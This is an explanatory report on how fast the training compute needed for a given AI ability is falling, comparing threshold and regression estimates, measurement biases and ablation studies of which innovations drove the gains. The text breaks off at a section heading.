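# Where algorithmic progress in frontier AI comes from, and how research funding affects it

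## What algorithmic progress is and what goes into it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the decline over time in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Developers can match a model from a few years ago with far fewer arithmetic operations than its makers used, because researchers have since found better network designs, training procedures and training text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, prefers the term "software progress", because much of the measured improvement may come from data and little from algorithms in the strict sense. "Algorithmic progress" is still the more common term, and it usually covers both data and algorithms.

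The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that the computing for a leading training run costs about $500 million. At that price, a method that halves the computation would save a developer about $250 million or let it train a better model for the same sum.

### Compute, training and scaling laws

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs that contain billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers step by step so that the model makes fewer errors on its examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a language model, it is roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer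 DeepSeek, uses 49 billion parameters on each token and processed 33 trillion tokens in its main training stage, which comes to roughly 10^25 FLOP. The largest training runs anywhere have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge and varied body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the resulting "base model" to practical tasks. Developers show it good worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and reward it for outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as correct answers to mathematics problems (reinforcement learning). Post-training has traditionally needed less compute than pretraining and more human labour. Developers publish little about how much compute they now use for it, so most estimates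 of algorithmic progress mainly reflect pretraining.

Analysts can measure progress in units of compute only because performance improves with compute in a fairly regular way. The regularity is known as a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a version that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to training runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but by less and less for each additional FLOP, which is why developers talk about tenfold increases in compute rather than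 ten-percent ones.

Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning follow a similar pattern, with more noise. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that spans many academic subjects. Other things equal, ten times more training compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of a correct answer, which corresponds to a score of about 69% instead of 50%.

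Bengio and colleagues stress that scaling laws are patterns in past data and could fail at sizes nobody has tried. They also note that the laws describe technical metrics, and that improving these may not make a model more useful. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvement was about what the scaling laws implied.

### Expressing an improvement in compute

On a plot of performance against training compute, a better method shifts the curve to the left, because the same performance takes less compute. The size of that shift, as a factor, is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calculates it by comparing a model trained with compute C by the old method to a second model that has the same C and also the innovation. The gain is C′ divided by C, where C′ is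 the compute the old method would have needed to match the second model. Ho and colleagues express the same ratio as a saving in compute, so that an algorithm is twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute.

Suppose an old method needs 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute to reach a score that a new method reaches with 10^23. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, always relative to a stated older method. If a laboratory switches from the old method to the new one and raises its training compute from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, its training compute grows 10-fold and its effective compute 30-fold. The new model should perform about as well as one trained by the old method with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. To divide such growth between its causes, analysts usually take logarithms, so that the factors add instead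 of multiplying. Here the new method accounts for 0.48 of the 1.48 orders of magnitude, or about a third.

A compute-equivalent gain depends on what is tested. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the post-training behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, improved instruction-following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have. It gave no gain on many other language tests. The gain can also depend on the size of the training run. An innovation is called scale-dependent if its gain changes with compute, usually by growing. This property is very important in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

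Developers can also choose whether to use an efficiency gain to lower costs or to improve performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more developers can afford a given performance, from a performance effect, where each developer gets more performance for the same spending. Catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an ability level that some model has already reached, is part of the access effect and may not move at the same speed as progress at the frontier. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This can greatly reduce the student's training compute, but it requires a teacher that already exists, so it does not directly raise the best performance anyone has achieved.

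### The kinds of improvement

Most kinds of improvement turn up together in DeepSeek's recent models, which makes them a convenient specimen.

Architecture is the layout of the network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its "mixture-of-experts" design uses only the 49 billion mentioned above to process each token. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge without computing with all of it at every step. The optimizer is the rule that converts the model's errors into changes to its weights. DeepSeek adopted a newer optimizer called Muon because it reaches a good result in less training.

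Developers can also use compute more efficiently, without a new architecture, by improving how they divide it between model size and data. The same budget can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. Ho and colleagues calculated that switching from the allocation rule of Kaplan and colleagues (2020) to that of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time.

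Data selection means choosing text from which a model learns more per token. *AutoData* (2026) gives an example from the NanoChat speedrun, a public leaderboard for training a small language model to a set score as fast as possible. Swapping one training corpus for another cut the training time by roughly 27%. If the machine performs the same number of operations per second with both corpora, this is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4.

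Algorithmic progress also includes new post-training methods. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into a single model. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques applied after pretraining and found that most improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They took these figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. Some of the techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, require no further training.

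Systems work is hard to classify because it saves time without saving FLOP. DeepSeek's engineers wrote chip-level code that performs calculations while data is still moving between processors, so the same operations finish sooner. They also sometimes recompute intermediate results to save memory, which increases the FLOP count. For a company that rents chips by the hour, this work is as good as a better algorithm, but a measure based on FLOP doesn't capture it. Systems work is still sometimes counted as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues, for example, include FlashAttention in their list of algorithmic improvements, which speeds up a central step of the network by moving less data through memory and leaves the result unchanged.

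Pilz and colleagues distinguish algorithmic progress, which improves the performance achieved with a given number of operations, from falling hardware prices, which increase the number of operations a dollar buys. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Over that period, operations per dollar doubled about every two years, a factor of 4, while the operations required halved about every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together these imply a fall in cost of about 160-fold, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

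Inference efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to run a trained model, is also distinct from training efficiency. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% of the FLOP per token that the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 needed. That saving recurs with every query, regardless of any change in training compute. Training and inference efficiency can also move in opposite directions. One method in the survey by Davidson and colleagues has a model write 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model pick the best. This improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but each answer took 200 times as much compute to produce.

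### From money to innovations

Funding for AI research pays for researchers, data and experiment compute, which is computation used to try out ideas rather than to do the final training run or serve users. Data is no longer a minor expense. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on it, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. It also reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

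Experiments are expensive because small ones can give misleading results. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The opposite can also happen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of effort on a model as weak as GPT-2, but it became essential for later, larger models. Testing an idea can therefore take a lot of hardware, even if the idea was easy to come up with. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to research and development.

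Economists summarise how research effort affects efficiency with a single exponent, r, called the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2 to the power r, so efficiency doubles if r = 1, quadruples if r = 2, and rises by about 41% if r = 0.5. Because effort is counted cumulatively, a laboratory on a flat budget takes longer to double it each time.

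Innovations spread between developers through open publication, staff moves and copying. Muon, for example, spread openly. It came out of speedruns on small language models, the kind of contest described above, and Jordan and colleagues described it in 2024. DeepSeek then used it for a model with more than a trillion parameters, and in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) refined it by applying the update separately to each of the network's "attention heads", the parallel units that relate tokens to one another. Staff moves are harder to observe, but engineers who change employers bring knowledge of what worked and, probably just as useful, what failed. Copying ranges from downloading a competitor's published weights to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of the competitor's model. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the performance of the model it was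 distilled from, using about 3% of the training compute.

When research benefits people who did not pay for it, economists call the benefit a spillover. Spillovers are incomplete, so a funder's choice of laboratory can matter. Mertens and colleagues found that the developer's identity accounted for at least 14% of the differences in test scores, separately from training compute and release date. Trade secrets are one possible reason, but the figure would also include any effects of better datasets, access to a strong teacher model or engineering skill.

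Tracing an innovation back to its funding requires distinguishing between the funder who pays for the research, the institution that performs it and the authors who publish it. The paper by Ho and colleagues has nine authors. Its performers are Epoch AI, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University, and two of the nine authors belong to more than one of them. A list of authors and affiliations does not identify the funder. If, hypothetically, a federal grant had paid for the universities' share of the work and a foundation for the rest, a count by affiliation would include two universities and a research institute but not the government. The same problem arises when a company pays for a doctoral student, or when a professor on a public salary spends part of the week at a company.

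To predict how a change in research funding would affect AI, we therefore need to know how fast the required compute is falling, which innovations are responsible, who paid for them, and how strongly the pace responds to funding. Published estimates for language models mostly put the fall at several-fold per year, with very wide margins of error.

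## Estimating the rate of progress from models already trained

Most estimates of how fast the compute required for a given level of ability is falling use data on existing models: their release dates, ability scores and training compute. Analysts commonly calculate the rate in one of two ways. In the threshold method, they fix a level of ability, find the least training compute that had reached it by each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. In the regression method, they fit an equation that predicts ability from compute and date, then calculate the rate from the fitted constants. The threshold method needs fewer assumptions, but it uses only the few models that reached the chosen level with less compute than any earlier model.

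### The threshold method

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Hernandez and Brown, applied the threshold method to image classification. The threshold was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in deep learning. AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet test images. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of later networks, mostly using open-source code and its suggested settings, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. The count is the FLOP per image, times the number of images in the training set, times the number of passes through it.

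GoogLeNet (2014) matched AlexNet with 4.3 times less compute, ShuffleNet v2 (2018) with 25 times less and EfficientNet (2019) with 44 times less. A factor of 44 over seven years means that efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold per year. Moore's law would have improved hardware 11-fold over the same period. GoogLeNet saved compute by needing 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, although each pass took 2.6 times more compute. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, and each took half as much compute.

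Hernandez and Brown could count the operations directly, so their measurement is about as clean as this kind gets, but it is still sensitive to how the networks were trained. AlexNet was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Smoothing the schedule on which the later networks reduced their learning rate often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with little effect on their final accuracy. The rate of progress also varies by task. On an English-French translation test, a 2017 transformer (the design behind today's language models) matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute, a gain of nearly fourfold per year.

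Retraining every large language model of the past few years would cost far more than any outside researcher can spend, so analysts use compute figures that developers disclose or others estimate. Many of these figures are rough.

### The regression method

Ho and colleagues (2024) started from the scaling law given above, in which the loss L falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow. They added time to it:

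L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−g(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−h(Y − Y₀))

Y is a model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants g and h measure how fast the two error terms shrink each year when model size and dataset stay the same. Better methods have the same effect as adding parameters and data. Effective parameters double every (α/g) ln 2 years, and effective data doubles every (β/h) ln 2 years. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates. If, for example, better methods doubled effective parameters every two years and effective data every year, effective compute would double every eight months.

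They fitted about 90 versions of this equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English. They chose a version that accurately predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. It implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of 2.7 per year (1.8 to 6.3). The widely repeated figure "3x per year" comes from this estimate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2–6x based on the same study.

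Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend and calculated that the improvement in methods between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold over those years. They called the extrapolation naive, and they found no compute saving of even 10,000-fold in their data. One reason is that hardly anyone trained very large language models in the early years, so there is nothing to compare modern small models with. In a separate calculation, they attributed 60–95% of the performance gains to compute and 5–40% to algorithms.

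This estimate covers only pretraining and stops in 2023. Its original interval also looks too narrow. When Epoch AI recalculated the estimate with updated data, the central figure was still 3x, but the 95% interval ran from 1.5x to 64x.

### Estimates since 2025

Prediction of Wikipedia text is a poor guide to what people now want from a model, and most practical benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the leading models score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study that Google DeepMind paid for, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

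score = σ(s(C − d))

where C is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With 1,324 scores, they could estimate C even for models that had never sat the same test.

They then related ability to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

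Here k is how much ability increases with extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in little besides compute. They found 12, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. A year's rise has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

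Dividing by k makes the result sensitive to which models are used to estimate k. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4x per year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals range from 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it, so their central estimate of 6x depends on a dozen models from a single company.

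The survey by Epoch AI also includes much higher estimates from Aaron Scher, who used the threshold method on language models from 2023 to 2025. He divided an index of ten benchmarks into levels and fitted a line to the record-setting models at each level. The training compute needed to reach a level fell 16-fold per year according to the median line, and nearly 60-fold according to an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted. After considering other evidence, he guessed 20-fold.

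At the low end, Epoch AI lists a rate of 3x from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). Anson Ho, who led both of the regression studies above, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. His best guess was 10x per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 50x. He added that he might have guessed differently on another day.

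| Estimate | Method | What it measures | Factor per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Threshold | Compute to match AlexNet at image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | None given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Regression | Pretraining compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%, as recalculated) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Regression, with k from model families | Compute for a given ability on 38 benchmarks, mostly pretraining | 6 | 1–50 (across three Llama generations) |
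| Whitfill and colleagues | Regression | Compute for a given ability, mostly pretraining | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Scher, in the survey by Epoch AI | Threshold | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025, mostly pretraining | 16–60; overall guess 20 | 2–200 (80%, for the guess) |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgment | All training compute, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

Later work still uses these figures. *The Closing Window*, a policy paper from August 2026, quotes a range of 3x to 60x, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, takes its rates from estimates made between 2022 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the institute's work with entries up to mid-September 2026, includes no newer estimate of the rate than Anson Ho's.

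Two cruder checks give similar or slightly lower estimates. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI used the usual relation between compute and MMLU scores to estimate a training efficiency gain of 2–5x per year. The second check uses the price of running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Gundlach and colleagues found a 3.2-fold yearly fall (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) in the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for open-weight models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This figure is only loosely comparable, because inference efficiency and training efficiency can improve at different rates.

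Different approaches all point to several-fold progress per year, which Anson Ho finds somewhat reassuring. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the approaches overlap. Epoch AI's staff made three of the six estimates in the table, and Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI's database, so an error in that database would affect several estimates at once.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

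Some of the spread in the table arises because the estimates measure different kinds of progress. Scher estimated catch-up progress, which is directly observable from scores, dates and compute figures. Frontier progress is how much new methods raise the best performance available for a given amount of compute. Measuring it directly would require, for example, training GPT-4 again with 10 or 100 times the compute but only the techniques of 2023. Nobody has done that, so analysts estimate frontier progress from scaling laws or a regression.

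Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier in most cases. Followers can distil the leader's model or train on text it has written, and they already know that the goal is achievable. But the frontier rate could be higher if extra compute adds little ability at the top, since even a modest improvement in method would then equal an enormous increase in compute.

The access effect described earlier depends on the catch-up rate. The frontier rate determines how much better the leading model will be next year if its developer's compute budget stays the same.

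### What distorts the measurements

Each line in the threshold method starts from the first model to reach a given level, however wastefully its developer trained it. Many people in the field think xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were trained wastefully, with large amounts of compute making up for weaker methods. In Scher's data, Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the higher levels, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, and the line fitted at that level fell 30,000-fold per year. Epoch AI describes a more extreme case, in which OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4 and matched its performance approximately, with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain per month compounds to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold per year.

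These slopes mostly reflect the gap in efficiency between two companies, since no one's methods improved that much in a week or a month. Wasteful models explain only part of Scher's result. When he removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, which is a good reason to prefer the median. Gaps in the data can have the same effect as waste. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it is missing from the data because there is no sufficiently reliable estimate of its compute.

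Errors at the other end of the line distort the estimate just as much. The threshold method uses the lowest compute figure at each date, so it is especially likely to select a figure that is mistakenly low. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates around 200x, until he found that the database had incorrect entries for a couple of models.

Distilled models also make the later end of the line too low, because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded known distilled models from their main estimate, and including them lowered the rate from about 6x to about 5x. This is somewhat reassuring, but developers often do not disclose distillation, so both versions of the dataset may contain distilled models. OpenAI's o3, for instance, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

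Developers can also choose training data that resembles the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text over time. Both make newer models look more efficient than they are in ordinary use. In 2023 hardly anyone trained models to use software tools over many steps, so an index with many such tasks also makes models from that year look worse than they seemed at the time.

Progress appears to be uneven across benchmarks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that the best models reach on six benchmarks with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary on older models and checked it on newer ones. On four of the six, the share of newer models above the boundary was within two percentage points of the share expected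 from the older models. On mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept rising.

This is hard to reconcile with a tenfold general gain every year, which should have moved the boundary on every test where scores could still rise. Developers may have worked hardest on mathematics, or recent training methods may suit it better. Either way, the measured rate depends on how much mathematics is in the index.

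Most compute figures leave out post-training. This hardly matters for older models, but xAI used a great deal of compute to post-train Grok 4, and a figure that omits it understates the compute used to train the model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also use more compute per answer, and their scores usually come from the setting that uses the most. An analyst who leaves such models out avoids these problems but misses a large recent improvement. Anson Ho's 10x includes an allowance for post-training, which is one reason to treat it as a judgment.

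### Do better-funded laboratories have better methods?

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a problem with the regression method that would remain even with perfect records. Ho and colleagues (2024) let methods improve with time but assumed that, at any given date, every laboratory's methods are equally good. In reality, some laboratories have better methods than others, and these differences may be related to how much compute each one uses. A company with good methods may attract more investment and so train larger models. In that case, the regression attributes to compute some gains that came from better methods, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If weaker laboratories use extra compute to keep up, the estimate is too high.

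A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that methods really improve 10x per year, training compute grows 5x per year, and a laboratory with 10 times the average compute for its year has methods about 3 times as efficient as the average. A regression on compute and date alone would then give an estimate of only about 2.7x progress per year. If that laboratory's methods were instead half as efficient as the average, the estimate would be about 54x.

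The general formula, with everything in orders of magnitude, is

measured rate = (p − ρc)/(1 + ρ)

where p is the true yearly gain from methods, c is the yearly growth in compute, and ρ is the gain in efficiency that goes with each tenfold increase in compute above the year's average. The two cases have ρ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.3. Neither value is extreme, yet the two answers are about as far apart as the lowest and highest estimates for language models in the table. Anson Ho accepts that, because of this problem, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his 2024 paper estimated, and he calls the objection potentially devastating.

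Ho and colleagues (2025) avoid part of the problem by estimating the value of compute within families of models that share a recipe. The price is that they have only 12 models to do it with. Mertens and colleagues have far more data, since their regression covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and they include a separate term for the developer:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log c + δ + ν + ε

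Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, so the left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, and c is the model's training compute. The term δ changes with the release period but is the same for all developers, so it captures shared progress. The term ν is constant for each developer and captures its lasting advantage, or "secret sauce". The term ε captures whatever is particular to one model.

Between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), δ rose by 0.69. A tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to a rise of 0.79, so the gain matches a 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5-fold, increase in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly rate is roughly 3.5x. This is close to the 2024 estimate, even though Mertens and colleagues allow for differences between developers and use a quite different test.

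Their developer effects are mixed evidence on how funding affects progress. All the major developers get more performance from a given amount of compute than small ones. DeepSeek's advantage is 2.3-fold and Microsoft's is 60-fold, although Microsoft's Phi models learn largely from synthetic text, so part of its advantage may come from compute spent on another model. On this comparison, bigger organisations have better methods. However, developers that train larger models tend to be somewhat less efficient, though not to a statistically significant degree. The data therefore do not establish the direction of Whitfill's bias.

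Developer terms also remove only part of the bias, because they capture only advantages that last throughout the period, and efficiency varies widely within a single company. After the regression controls for developer and date, the major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are still 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. If a company gives its largest compute budgets to its most promising recipes, the bias Whitfill described remains.

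The 7.5x figure also changes a lot with the sample. All of the gain comes between the first and middle periods, with none after mid-2024. For the 122 models from major developers, the coefficients imply a gain of only about 2.2x, which is not statistically distinguishable from none. For the larger half of those models, they imply about 50x, because extra compute appears to help much less there. Errors in the compute figures would also make compute appear to help less, and those figures are least accurate for large proprietary models. These results support an estimate of "several-fold", but nothing more exact.

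Mertens and colleagues' best-known finding is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They compared the top models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. By their figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute, which adds 2.9 to the log-odds of a correct answer. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the developer's advantage adds 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's own standards subtracts 1.3. The total improvement is 2.5, which is less than the contribution from compute alone.

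The figure for GPT-4.5's compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect, and it is suspiciously high. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute would contribute 2.1, which is still most of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any of LifeArchitect's estimates. The top model is then DeepSeek-V3, for which compute contributes 1.5, about twice the 0.7 from shared progress.

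A large share for compute mainly reflects how quickly developers increased their spending, and methods may have improved quickly too. If compute had stayed flat over these two years, any improvement would have had to come from better methods.

Further down the range, the same data show much larger reductions in compute. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 15% on MMLU-Pro (after a correction for guessing) with about 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and developers' own advantages contributed about equally. If small developers are included, the reduction is nearly 8,000-fold. The dataset therefore gives 7.5x for the average model, 50x for the model from a major developer that used the least compute, and 8,000x for the model from any developer that used the least. Similar differences in which models are compared probably explain much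 of the gap between Scher's estimate and the others.

These results come mainly from one multiple-choice exam. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, shared progress was larger, at 11x, and compute's share at the frontier was about 75%. The more serious limit is that Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. When they included these models, compute still mattered most, but by a smaller margin. In the data that Ho and colleagues (2025) used, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

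## Finding which algorithms produced the gains

Threshold lines and regressions measure how fast the required compute falls, but they don't identify the innovations responsible, because each new model differs from its predecessors in dozens of ways. To isolate the effect of one change, researchers have to train models that differ only in that change and compare them.

Hans Gundlach, who also led the inference price study mentioned above, did this with colleagues at MIT for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for the decade up to 2023.

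### Removing one component at a time

In an ablation, researchers replace one component of a working system with an older or simpler one and measure how much worse the system performs. Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern language model of only 3.6 million parameters. For each replacement, they tried several learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each training step. They measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

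| Component | Older option | Newer option | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
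| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | Inverse square root or linear | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes alone doubles efficiency. Their gains also don't multiply when the changes are combined, although analysts usually assume that they do. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" model by reverting four components to their older versions together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern model would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro model, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Compared with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017, the modern model had a predicted gain of 21.7x and a measured gain of 7.9x.

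They attribute this to components being suited to the system around them. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it there would overestimate how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the figures of 1.33x and 7.9x come from curves fitted to many models, while individual training runs give 2.7x and 5.9x. Those are still well below the products, so crediting each innovation with its own ablation result would overstate the total progress.

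The 7.9x also leaves out some innovations that are hard to test in a tiny model. Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures for these from other papers: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9x gives a total of about 76x, which is about 1/290 of the 22,000x.

### Comparing slopes

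An ablation at one small size cannot detect a gain that grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained each design at a dozen or more sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

C is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated irreducible loss for this text. The curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and α is its steepness. If two designs have the same α, their lines are parallel and the better design reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every size. If the better design has a larger α, that factor grows with size.

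Gundlach and colleagues found an α of 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the Retro model and 0.093 for the modern one. The last two are Transformers, the design that replaced LSTMs. α differs little between the two Transformers but is much lower for the LSTM. To match the Retro Transformer's loss, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows as C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C roughly doubles this factor. It is about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and about 1,300 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the figure they use for 2023. That figure comes from a trend line through notable models and is well below the largest training runs of that year.

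An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size memory at each step. A detail from the start of a passage can affect a later prediction only if it remains in memory through all the updates in between. A Transformer instead uses a step called attention to compare each token directly with all the earlier ones and draw information from those that are relevant. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Transformers can also process all the tokens of a training passage at the same time, which makes better use of parallel chips. This shortens training but doesn't reduce the FLOP it requires, so it is not part of the 1,300x.

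Researchers did not always expect designs to differ in slope. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues trained LSTMs and another kind of recurrent network on increasing amounts of text and found nearly identical slopes, even though the designs differed considerably. Because both designs were recurrent, this finding is compatible with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, who also found little change in slope within the Transformer family. For instance, changing the optimizer from SGD to AdamW hardly altered the slope.

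The other scale-dependent innovation is a correction to how developers divided compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020 that most of any additional compute should go into a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, using a model called Chinchilla, showed that developers should increase N and D at similar rates. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with the constants Gundlach and colleagues used, gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

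Gundlach and colleagues used that formula to calculate how much compute the older Kaplan rule wastes, without training any models. At 10^20 FLOP, the rule wastes only about a fifth of the compute. Correcting it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 level, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 18 at 10^24 FLOP. These figures depend on the formula being accurate at large sizes.

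### Dividing the total

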